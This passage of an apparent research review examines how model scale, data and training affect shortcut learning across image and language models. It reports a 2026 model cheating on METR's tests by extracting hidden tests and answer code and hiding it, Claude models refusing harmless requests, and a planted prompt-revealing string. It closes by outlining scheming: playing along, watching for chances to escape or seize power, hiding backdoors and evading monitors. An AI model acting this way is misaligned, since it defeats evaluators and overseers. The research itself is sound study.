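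| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 14.5% | 53.3% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 10.7% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 24.9% | 36.5% |
| Convolutional, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 22.5% | 35.1% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers, three times as wide | 211 million | 19.5% | 39.7% |

Larger convolutional networks and transformers did better than smaller ones after pretraining on the larger dataset, but neither kind improved consistently with size after the smaller one. Convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet performed about the same at every size, whereas Pham and colleagues found steady gains in ResNets, though their comparisons started from smaller networks. The transformers' two pretraining runs also altered the training images differently, so the number of images may not explain the whole gap.

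The base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K fitted all the Waterbirds training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and still recognised 89.3% of new birds in its worst group, so zero training error is not harmful in itself. Ghosal and colleagues say these models generalise better from the exceptions, much as large language models did from rare counterexamples to word overlap.

As with CLIP, part of the improvement is better recognition. Average error fell by 70% from the tiny transformer to the base one, and worst-group error fell by 62%. A more direct test of sensitivity to backgrounds placed the same bird on land and on water. Among birds the network had classified correctly, changing the background changed the answer 22.4% of the time for the tiny transformer and 6.1% for the base one. The larger network was therefore less sensitive to backgrounds, though probably in large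 part because it recognised the birds more confidently.

Transformers may not be special in this respect. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a large convolutional network with similar pretraining, and finds no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

### Which differences matter

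Whether a larger network helps seems to depend on pretraining, while the cases where it does worse come from combining weighting with a perfect fit to the training data. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing these factors together in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and balanced the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, without using the group labels. They compared discarding images, showing the smaller class more often, and giving it extra weight.

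With the right balancing method for each dataset, larger networks did better. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and by up to 40 points among those that didn't. With the wrong method, or with no balancing, larger networks did no better or did worse. The worst results were on CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, in which the shortcut is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham's team with balanced classes. Size then helped much more on Waterbirds, but the trend on CelebA remained flat.

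Whether discarding data helps depends on where the exceptions to the shortcut are. Discarding images of non-blond people from CelebA helps because it raises the share of blond men. Discarding landbirds from Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy because it also removes about 70% of the landbirds on water.

Stopping time matters most when training gives the rare class extra weight or repeats its examples. On CelebA and CivilComments, long training with either method made worst-group accuracy collapse until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks had overfitted the few exceptions in the rare class, and stopping at the right time appeared to prevent most of the drop. In the word-overlap experiments, longer training helped, perhaps because the counterexamples had no extra weight and took many passes to learn.

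Such choices can matter as much as size. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues report a worst-group error of 27.4% when researchers select the model using validation images labelled by group, and 33.6% when they don't. The ResNet-50 that You and colleagues trained had a worst-group error of 64.3%. LaBonte and colleagues note that the dataset also contains some wrong labels. It has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a few wrong labels among them could noticeably change what a network learns.

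## Shortcuts that large language models pick up from prompts and post-training

The examples in a prompt can form a dataset, though one far smaller than Waterbirds. If a language model receives four film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth without a label, it will usually continue with a suitable one. This is called in-context learning, where the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. With so few examples, an accidental cue can easily match every label.

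In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted such cues in prompts. They picked one label, such as "positive", and added a trigger to the end of the examples with that label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." Within the prompt, the trigger predicted the label as well as the sentiment did. They then added the same trigger to the end of test reviews with the other label. A model that follows the trigger gets these reviews wrong, so they measured shortcut reliance by the fall in accuracy.

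They compared two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The table averages their results over two sets of film reviews and one set of product reviews. Accuracy is in per cent and the drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
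| GPT2-large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

### Whether larger models are lazier

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in a prompt. In their most striking comparison, the trigger word lowered average performance by 1.04 points for GPT2-base and 33.71 points for the larger GPT-2 model. But GPT2-base was right only about half the time even without the trigger, so it hadn't learned the task and its performance had little room to fall.

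A model with 50% accuracy can still lose accuracy, because one that always followed the trigger would score 0%. GPT2-base came close to this on product reviews, where the trigger sentence lowered its accuracy from 52.4% to 9.9%. Its very small average drop with the trigger word therefore suggests that it ignored both the word and the sentiment, rather than that it was robust.

The OPT models make a better comparison because all four could do the task. With the trigger word, the largest model's drop was twice the smallest's, but the two models in between dropped less than the smallest, so the trend depends on the largest model alone. With the trigger sentence, there is no clear trend, and on product reviews the largest OPT model dropped 34.6 points and the smallest 49.8. GPT2-large, which is smaller than any of the OPT models, had the largest average drop with both triggers.

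The researchers report the same reversal in a second task, information extraction, but their OPT results contradict that claim. In one version, the model had to find the director's name in a question about a film. The examples in the prompt had a marker on both sides of the director's name, while the test questions had the marker around an actor's name. Across two datasets and two kinds of marker, the 13-billion-parameter model always lost less accuracy than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. In the case with the largest difference, the larger model lost 6.6 points and the smaller one lost 15.6.

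Even where a larger model does follow the trigger more, this may be a side effect of learning better from examples. The trigger predicted the label in the prompt's examples, so a model that ignores it has missed a real pattern. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar explanation in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, citing work in which larger models used additional examples to learn new pairings of inputs and labels, while smaller ones could not.

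This defence of the larger models is reasonable but incomplete. The words "positive" and "negative" make it fairly obvious that the task is about sentiment. Adding triggers to the prompt also changed accuracy on ordinary reviews by at most 6.4 points, so the models could still do the intended task. But in prompts with eight examples, a trigger that appeared in only one example caused a larger drop than one that appeared in four. A model that used the evidence sensibly would rely less on the rarer cue. Perhaps the models partly copy whichever label followed the same sentence earlier in the prompt.

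Song and colleagues cite three studies in which larger models relied on shortcuts no less than smaller ones, and five, including Tang's, in which they relied on them more. Those five studies cover several different shortcuts, such as repeating the most common answer in the examples, rather than replicating one experiment. On HANS, larger prompted models did worse on word overlap in one generation of Llama and better in the next. Larger models clearly aren't immune to shortcuts in prompts, but the evidence that they are generally more susceptible is weak.

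### Prompts that leave the task open

If a prompt's examples are labelled only 0 and 1, the intended cue can be unclear. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used such prompts to test which cues a model tends to use, much as MSGS did for fine-tuned models. In one prompt, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive film reviews, and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the subject. The label the model then gives to a positive restaurant review shows which of the two it uses.

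One study tested two versions of GPT-3, the original and one further trained to follow instructions, with 16 examples per prompt. Both relied much more on a review's sentiment than on cues such as its length, its final punctuation mark or the presence of the word "food". On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on superficial cues such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning. The two versions also differ in their pretraining data, so the additional training may not be the only reason for this difference.

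These experiments show that a very large model doesn't automatically follow whatever superficial cue fits the examples. GPT-3 is much larger than any OPT model Tang and colleagues tested, yet it mostly ignored individual words in reviews. The experiments don't compare model sizes, because smaller versions of GPT-3 often did no better than chance on the harder tasks.

The difference could come from the prompts. Tang's triggers were artificially added to prompts with only four examples, and the drop generally shrank as the number of examples grew. Triggers at the end of a text also had more effect than those in random positions. Position can't fully explain the difference, though, since GPT-3 tended to rely on sentiment even when the competing cue was the final punctuation mark.

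A model's strong preference for one cue is hard to change through the prompt. When Si and colleagues wanted the instruction-trained GPT-3 to use a less obvious cue, it did so in 30.5% of test cases on average. Telling it which cue to use raised this to 54.7%, and giving examples that fitted only that cue raised it to 51.6%. Adding a short explanation to each example worked best, at 64.3%. The instruction had almost no effect on the original GPT-3.

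### Accidental patterns in post-training data

A shortcut in a prompt has no effect on the next conversation, but one in the training data can stay in the model's parameters. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training with rewards) that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers typically combine many smaller datasets for post-training, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental patterns from these datasets.

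They traced many of these patterns in Tülu 3, an assistant for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the post-training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formal language by writing code, even when the request has nothing to do with programming.

The strongest evidence that the data cause such behaviour comes from questions about inventions. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false assumption in a question, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to object to questions in this form even when the assumption is true. For example, it denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples that accept true claims. Both changes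 made the mistake less common, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Murray and colleagues compared how strongly the three versions had learned three accidental patterns:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian get short answers.
- Requests containing "Write a Python function" get code with no introductory sentence.
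- Maths problems with a backstory about a character get solutions in a particular format.

The researchers added each pattern's cue to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. Every version had learned the patterns to a significant degree. The smallest version learned them most consistently, but there was no steady trend with size.

This is good evidence that a fifty-fold increase in parameters doesn't remove such patterns, but weak evidence about any smaller effect of size. The comparison covers only one model of each size and only three patterns. The researchers also used the 8-billion-parameter version as their main testbed, so they were more likely to notice patterns that are strong in that version.

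The training data may also lack examples that would teach a larger model to drop the pattern. In the word-overlap experiments, large models improved by learning from the rare pairs that contradicted the shortcut. If nearly all the Malay questions in the data have short answers, nothing in the data indicates that a long answer would ever be suitable. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that post-training data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely specify all the situations in which it should and shouldn't occur.

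The later stages of Tülu 3's post-training strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them either. When a problem contains LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, Tülu 3 is more likely to use a software library that it has no way to run. This pattern survived reinforcement learning on maths problems even though it causes wrong answers. In one of the maths datasets, 23% of the problems contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data, and the solutions in that dataset often use the library. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model use the library about 50% more often and get more answers wrong, because it made up the library's output.

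### Similar failures in commercial models

Murray and colleagues also searched for such failures in commercial models, most of them from late 2025. Their program combined features of prompts, such as the topic or the wording, and kept the combinations that produced the worst behaviour. It then counted how many of the 75 resulting prompts for each model and type of failure caused a failure. The table shows the percentages for three Claude models from Anthropic, which sells Haiku as its smallest model and Opus as its largest.

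| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly contradicts the user | 52 | 39 | 9 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Writes unnecessary code | 28 | 15 | 32 |
| Analyses a problem but ignores the user's distress | 12 | 91 | 39 |

Opus did far better on the first two failures but not on the others. These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic hasn't published the models' parameter counts or training data. They also come from prompts chosen to cause failures, so they are a poor guide to how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

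One of Haiku's failures resembles that of the Waterbirds networks, which could recognise the bird but didn't rely on it. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku answers that this is incorrect and then gives 5+8=13 as the correct answer. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?" in another 20. Something about the wording apparently triggers the contradiction, even though the model can do the sum. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions of the question without finding a clear pattern, and had no access to the training data that might explain the failure.

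### Planted data in pretraining

Models can also pick up accidental patterns during pretraining, where size seems to matter more. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained four versions of the open language model OLMo 2, with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They changed 1.8% of the training text to run ten experiments at once, adding, for example, answers to benchmark questions, facts about invented things, and a string of characters that trains the model to reveal its prompt.

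The effects of the changes to the training data generally grew with model size. Larger models gained more from the leaked benchmark answers and answered questions about the invented facts better, but the secret string worked even in the smallest model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, repeating the leaked answers four times during training raised accuracy on those questions by about one point, while repeating them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

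These effects differ from the shortcut reliance that a conflict test measures, because the planted material doesn't compete with an intended cue. A model that has memorised an invented fact is right about the text it was trained on. The result is still relevant, because a greater ability to learn from rare text could help a larger model learn the exceptions to a shortcut, but could also make it more sensitive to rare accidental patterns. The largest version of Tülu 3 hadn't learned the tested patterns most strongly, which doesn't fit a simple rule that this sensitivity increases with size. But those patterns came from fine-tuning, and even the smallest version of Tülu 3 is about three times as large as the largest model in the pretraining study.

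### Longer reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can increase the computation spent on a question without changing the model's size. The extra computation often helps, and step-by-step reasoning improved several prompted models' accuracy on HANS. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which longer reasoning makes some models less accurate.

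In one task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Hours of study was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study. As it was asked to reason more, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate.

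Of the nine models that Gema and colleagues tested without examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini clearly got worse when asked to reason for longer. DeepSeek R1 got worse in part, Qwen3-32B improved, and the rest showed no clear trend. When the models set their own reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse with longer reasoning.

Sleep and stress are unusual shortcuts because the prompt contained no grades from which the models could have learned to use them. They are plausible causes of bad grades, and a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to produce reasons for giving them weight. Relying on them also takes more computation than relying on hours of study, so the models didn't use them to save computation.

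Adding 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt made every model more accurate. It also stopped accuracy from declining with longer reasoning in every model that had been asked to reason for longer, except o3-mini. The models' reasoning suggests that they looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on them. Examples in a prompt can correct a model's reliance on a poor cue if they contain evidence against it, just as Tang's examples could create that reliance.

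Familiar wording can act as a shortcut even when it leads a model into a long calculation. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One mentions a room of people and the probability that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added irrelevant puzzle sentences, probably because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

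Longer reasoning and larger size don't necessarily cause the same failures. Gema and colleagues also tested models on tasks from an earlier competition, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and longer reasoning caused little decline. The grades experiment is therefore evidence about how models use extra computation on a question, not about the effects of model size.

### Cheating by a 2026 frontier model

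Newer models can also get a high score by attacking the test itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June 2026 release to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

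METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide what it had done.

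The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. The figures below come from Buntz (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are most needed to estimate a long time horizon. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

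Cheating, like a shortcut, produces a good score without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. But a model can follow a shortcut without any information about the grading, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol obtained such information and used it to pass. Cheating this way can take several steps and considerable programming skill, so it isn't necessarily easy.

Researchers can detect exploits by inspecting what the model did, or by closing the loophole and checking whether the model still passes. Conflict tests aren't designed to detect exploits.

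More capable models might cheat more even if they rely less on simple cues, because a model that programs poorly can't extract hidden source code. METR's results don't show whether size itself has this effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol differs from earlier models in many ways. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts can influence how often models cheat.

The distinction between cheating and using a shortcut is less clear when a model learns to cheat during training. If many training tasks have loopholes, looking for them works in training but fails when a user needs a real solution. That would be close to a shortcut, though it depends on a weakness in the task rather than a cue in the input. A count of cheating attempts can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat this way.

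## How capacity and data could change the feature a network uses

The seven cases don't show a single trend, partly because the researchers varied different things.

| Case | Varied | Held fixed | Measure | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape or texture, ViT-22B | Model size and training data together | Test images | Shape bias | Less reliance on texture, but size and data can't be separated |
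| CLIP on changed images | Image source, captions, loss, amount of data | Network design, in the main comparisons | Effective robustness | Depends on the source; more images of the same kind make no difference |
| Animal backgrounds in CLIP | Model size | Training images and, roughly, length of training | Drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds | Smaller drop in larger models, but other errors shrink in proportion |
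| Word overlap | Model size | Fine-tuning data, number of passes | HEUR score | Less reliance on HANS and ALSQA, little change on PAWS |
| Grammar or surface cues | Amount of pretraining text | Fine-tuning data and, from 10 million words up, model size | Linguistic bias score | More use of grammar, though Llama 2 later preferred surface cues |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Model size | Training data, weight of each group | Worst-group error | Worse with weighted training, flat with ordinary training, often better after broad pretraining |
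| Triggers in prompts | Model size | Prompt and trigger | Drop in accuracy when the trigger misleads | No steady trend |

Greater model size reduced shortcut reliance most clearly on HANS and increased it most clearly in weighted training on small image datasets. Both experiments held the training data fixed, so the effect of size itself varies between settings. An explanation has to include what the network learned beforehand and which features help it fit its training data.

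### Predictivity and availability

A network can prefer the worse of two cues because that cue is easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The researchers built examples from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the intended cue, and mixed them into 100 inputs:

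x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

The vectors w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set the strength of each cue. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but no better at predicting the label. The two cues are correlated, so even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it.

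In one experiment, the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. All the networks were trained on 3,200 examples, and those with more layers had a larger shortcut bias. In another experiment, both cues were right 90% of the time and the shortcut was 32 times as strong. Networks with nonlinear units, whose output isn't proportional to their input, had a larger shortcut bias than linear networks.

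The paper also analyses a very wide network with one hidden layer. A linear network of this kind has no bias towards the more available cue. If the network has a common kind of nonlinear unit, it is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product α · μ, where α is the cue's strength and μ is the distance of each class from the boundary on that cue. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. This figure is a rough guide because the proof uses several approximations. Since the analysis already assumes a very wide network, extra width alone shouldn't remove the bias.

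When researchers enlarged the birds in the Waterbirds photographs, removed patches of the background or added noise to it, networks relied more on the bird, even though the background still matched the label just as often. These changes also affected a network pretrained on ImageNet.

The result for depth seems to conflict with the auxiliary-verb experiments, in which extra layers helped models follow the structure of a sentence. The results probably differ because the intended cues take different numbers of steps to find. In the artificial data, the intended cue is a weak signal that a single layer can detect. Finding the main auxiliary takes several steps, which extra layers can provide.

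### An illustrative model

An invented example shows how data and capacity could each change which cue a network uses. Suppose training chooses the cue with the lowest value of

objective = error + λ × cost

where error is the share of training examples that the cue gets wrong, cost is how hard the cue is to learn, and λ sets how much cost matters. The shortcut has an error of 0.05 and a cost of 1. The intended cue has an error of 0.01 and a cost of 10. The intended cue wins if 0.01 + 10λ is less than 0.05 + λ, so λ must be below 0.04/9, or about 0.0044.

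| Situation | Shortcut: error, cost | Intended cue: error, cost | Intended cue wins if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05, 1 | 0.01, 10 | 0.0044 |
| More varied data | 0.20, 1 | 0.01, 10 | 0.021 |
| More capacity | 0.05, 1 | 0.01, 4 | 0.013 |
| Both changes | 0.20, 1 | 0.01, 4 | 0.063 |
| Equal errors | 0.01, 1 | 0.01, 10 | no positive value |

If λ is 0.01, the network starts with the shortcut, because the shortcut's total is 0.06 and the intended cue's is 0.11. Either change is enough to make it switch to the intended cue. More varied data raises the shortcut's total to 0.21, and more capacity lowers the intended cue's total to 0.05.

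Several real cases are consistent with the idea that more varied data makes a network rely less on shortcuts. CLIP recognised drawings much better when its training images included some, and language models lost most of their advantage on HANS when researchers removed the rare training examples in which word overlap pointed to the wrong answer. Training on a larger sample of the same web images, which adds no such variety, barely reduced CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

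In the tests of grammar against surface cues, both kinds of cue give equal errors. Under this model, a network would then always rely on the cue that is easier to use, however small λ became. If the model is right, a smaller λ can't explain why RoBERTa-base often used grammar in the 2020 tests, and pretraining must have made some grammatical cues easier to use than the surface cues they competed with.

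Capacity can also favour the shortcut. If a large network can memorise the exceptions at a cost of 2, the shortcut and the memorised exceptions together have an error of 0 and a cost of 3, which beats the intended cue at any λ. This resembles what happened in weighted training on Waterbirds. A larger network could plausibly lower any of these costs, so this cost model can fit almost any result after the fact and is testable only if someone measures the costs separately.

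### How the amount of data matters

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measured costs in this way for networks that classify coloured digits. They compare training to compressing the labels into the shortest possible message. The message has to describe the model and then correct its predictions, so its length is

total = model cost + N × data cost

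where N is the number of training examples and data cost is the average number of bits needed per label. Dividing by N gives data cost + (1/N) × model cost, so 1/N plays the same role as λ. If the invented errors and costs above were in bits, the intended cue would win from about 225 examples. It would need about 47 with more varied data and 75 with more capacity.

To measure a cue's model cost, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that cue was informative and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the cue. A cue therefore has a low model cost if a network learns it from few examples, even if using it takes a lot of computation.

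The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was easier to learn than its shape but predicted the label less reliably. As the training set grew, the networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape, as the theory predicts. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to learn many patterns to use them. In that version, networks relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and on the watermarks with more. More data can reduce reliance on a simple shortcut and later increase reliance on a complicated one.

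Across all the versions Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This is strong evidence for the theory in this task, because the costs came from networks trained on one cue at a time. However, they didn't vary model size, and cues in ordinary photographs are harder to separate than colours and watermarks.

When a network trains on billions of images, the difficulty of learning a common cue should hardly matter. The theory therefore predicts that CLIP will keep using backgrounds as long as they help it match images with captions.

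Marty and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that pretraining could make the intended cue easier to learn during fine-tuning. This would explain why larger networks did better on Waterbirds when pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but not consistently when pretrained on ImageNet. A larger network may benefit more from broad pretraining, but its size would help little if it learned little about birds during pretraining.

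### What extra layers can do

Some cues take many steps to compute. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models to determine whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. A model can instead predict the answer from superficial features, since provable statements tend to be mentioned more often and to come with more rules. These two features correlated with the answer at 0.43 and 0.28. The researchers added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlations to 0.08 and 0.02.

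They then increased the number of layers from 8 to 128 without adding training data. On problems of up to six steps, the range covered in training, the deepest models did almost as well when they answered directly as when they wrote out each step. On longer problems, writing out the steps still worked better. In tests with 8 layers, extra capacity for processing each token separately did not consistently help, so the kind of capacity matters too.

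When the models also learned to write out the steps, weakening the shortcut raised the accuracy of their direct answers by 7.1 points on the main test, with a margin of 3.0. Without that extra training, the estimated effect was −0.6 points, with a margin of 7.8. Vompa and Tammet think that a model without shortcuts may have nothing left to learn from. Their estimate is too uncertain to show this, but it fits the illustrative model, in which making the shortcut less reliable doesn't make the intended cue easier to learn.

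These experiments support the idea that depth can make a complicated cue easier to learn. They don't show that a deeper model would choose that cue over a good shortcut, because the researchers weakened the shortcuts at every model size. The tasks were also artificial.

### Why larger models learn from rare examples

Large models probably did better on HANS because they learned more from rare counterexamples. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) suggest that size helps because updates from common examples overwrite what a small model has just learned from a rare one, while a larger model keeps more of it until the next rare example.

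They first study a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task depends on a series of features, and a feature's value to the network is

u = π · s

where π is the task's share of the data and s is how much the feature contributes to that task. The best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest u. For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features in each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task, however much data it gets, while one of width 5 learns its best feature.

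Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and added two invented tasks to the text. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. They varied how often examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they did well on examples held back from training, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

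To test whether forgetting was responsible, the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed but bunched them together. They added one example to every batch, ten to every tenth batch, or as many as a hundred to every hundredth batch. Longer gaps made learning worse. They also measured how similar in direction the updates from ordinary text were to those from the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, this similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was close to zero, which suggests that ordinary text interfered less with the task.

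This is good evidence that size helps with rare tasks, and it could explain much of the difference on HANS. But a counterexample to word overlap is harder to learn from than these invented tasks, which used special sequences of symbols and had no competing shortcut. The counterexample looks like an ordinary pair of sentences, and the model already classifies it wrongly with high confidence. Huang and colleagues also caution that their explanation doesn't rule out others, such as larger models needing fewer examples.

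The same ability can lead to worse results on a small dataset. The OLMo models had up to 5,000 different training examples of each invented task, while Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. A network that memorizes those pictures may not learn what they have in common.

### Why training often learns the shortcut first

A network can also end up relying on a shortcut because of the order in which it learns features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network with one hidden layer that learns from examples with d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither input alone helps predict it. The third input is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share q of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

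At first, the influence of both cues grows at a similar rate, but the shortcut gets a head start. Its influence grows immediately in every hidden unit, while the extra push towards the intended cue is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs (about 100 for 10,000 inputs). The network soon gets most examples right by using the shortcut, and those examples then have little effect on its parameters. This slows learning of the intended cue, which depended mainly on the same examples.

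If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right on examples that match it and almost always wrong on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the intended cue without the shortcut. The proof holds for a wide range of network widths, so extra hidden units don't prevent it. The network also gets new examples at every step, so memorisation isn't the cause.

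LaBonte and Muthukumar then used simulations to study less extreme cases. With a larger share of exceptions, some hidden units learned the intended cue later in training. In a simplified calculation, its growth rate is

R = 2q(1 − q) · log((1 − q)/q)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when only 1% are, so the intended cue grows about four times as slowly in the second case. This fits the finding that BERT kept improving on HANS long after its standard accuracy had levelled off. It also fits the large effect of a few tie-breaking examples in the grammar tests, although those models had the advantage of pretraining.

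The theory explains why a network can come to rely on a shortcut, but not why model size matters. It also starts from an untrained network, whereas most of the language models had already learned a lot about grammar.

### Keeping both cues

A larger model may learn the intended cue without dropping the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, separate hidden units carried the two cues, and the network kept the shortcut even when it classified both ordinary examples and exceptions correctly. The digit classifiers also changed gradually from one cue to the other and used both for a period.

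The illustrative model can also include a network that uses both cues. Suppose that doing so gives an error of 0.008 at a cost of 11. Then the intended cue alone is best only if λ is between 0.002 and 0.0044. Below that range, the network uses both cues because the extra accuracy outweighs the extra cost. Similarly, networks in the watermark experiment relied on the reliable cue most at intermediate amounts of data.

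Larger CLIP models could have improved on both easy and hard backgrounds because they found more evidence in the animal, even if they relied on the background as much as before. Suppose a small network shown a cow on a beach finds 1 unit of evidence for "cow" in the animal and 2 units against it in the background, so it gets the answer wrong. A larger network that finds 4 units in the animal gets it right, even with the same 2 units against it. If fog reduces the evidence from the animal to 1 unit, the larger network makes the same mistake as the small one.

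On REFINED-BIAS, the more accurate models were more sensitive to both shape and texture, which fits this account, though only a few models were tested. The Waterbirds results fit less well, because the larger pretrained transformers were less sensitive to the background, but that may be only because they recognised the birds more confidently. A better test would gradually weaken the intended cue and record when models of different sizes start to follow the shortcut.

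## What the trend implies for cost-based arguments against scheming

The cost-based argument against scheming, which shortcuts seem to support, has three steps:

1. If several models would do equally well in training, training tends to produce one that needs less computation.
2. A schemer needs reasoning that other models can do without.
3. So training tends to produce models that don't scheme.

Carlsmith describes the second step in detail. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it can safely escape or seize power yet. If it undermines its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding backdoors in the code it writes, it also has to avoid getting caught and keep its excuses consistent.

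He thinks a capable model could easily decide to play along. Checking for opportunities seems harder to him if developers keep monitoring the model and setting traps, just as it would be hard to plan a coup in a state where police try to lure people into one. Undermining the developers takes the most effort because the model has to act differently from an aligned one, but a schemer can skip this and only pretend to be aligned.

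### How much weight the authors give it

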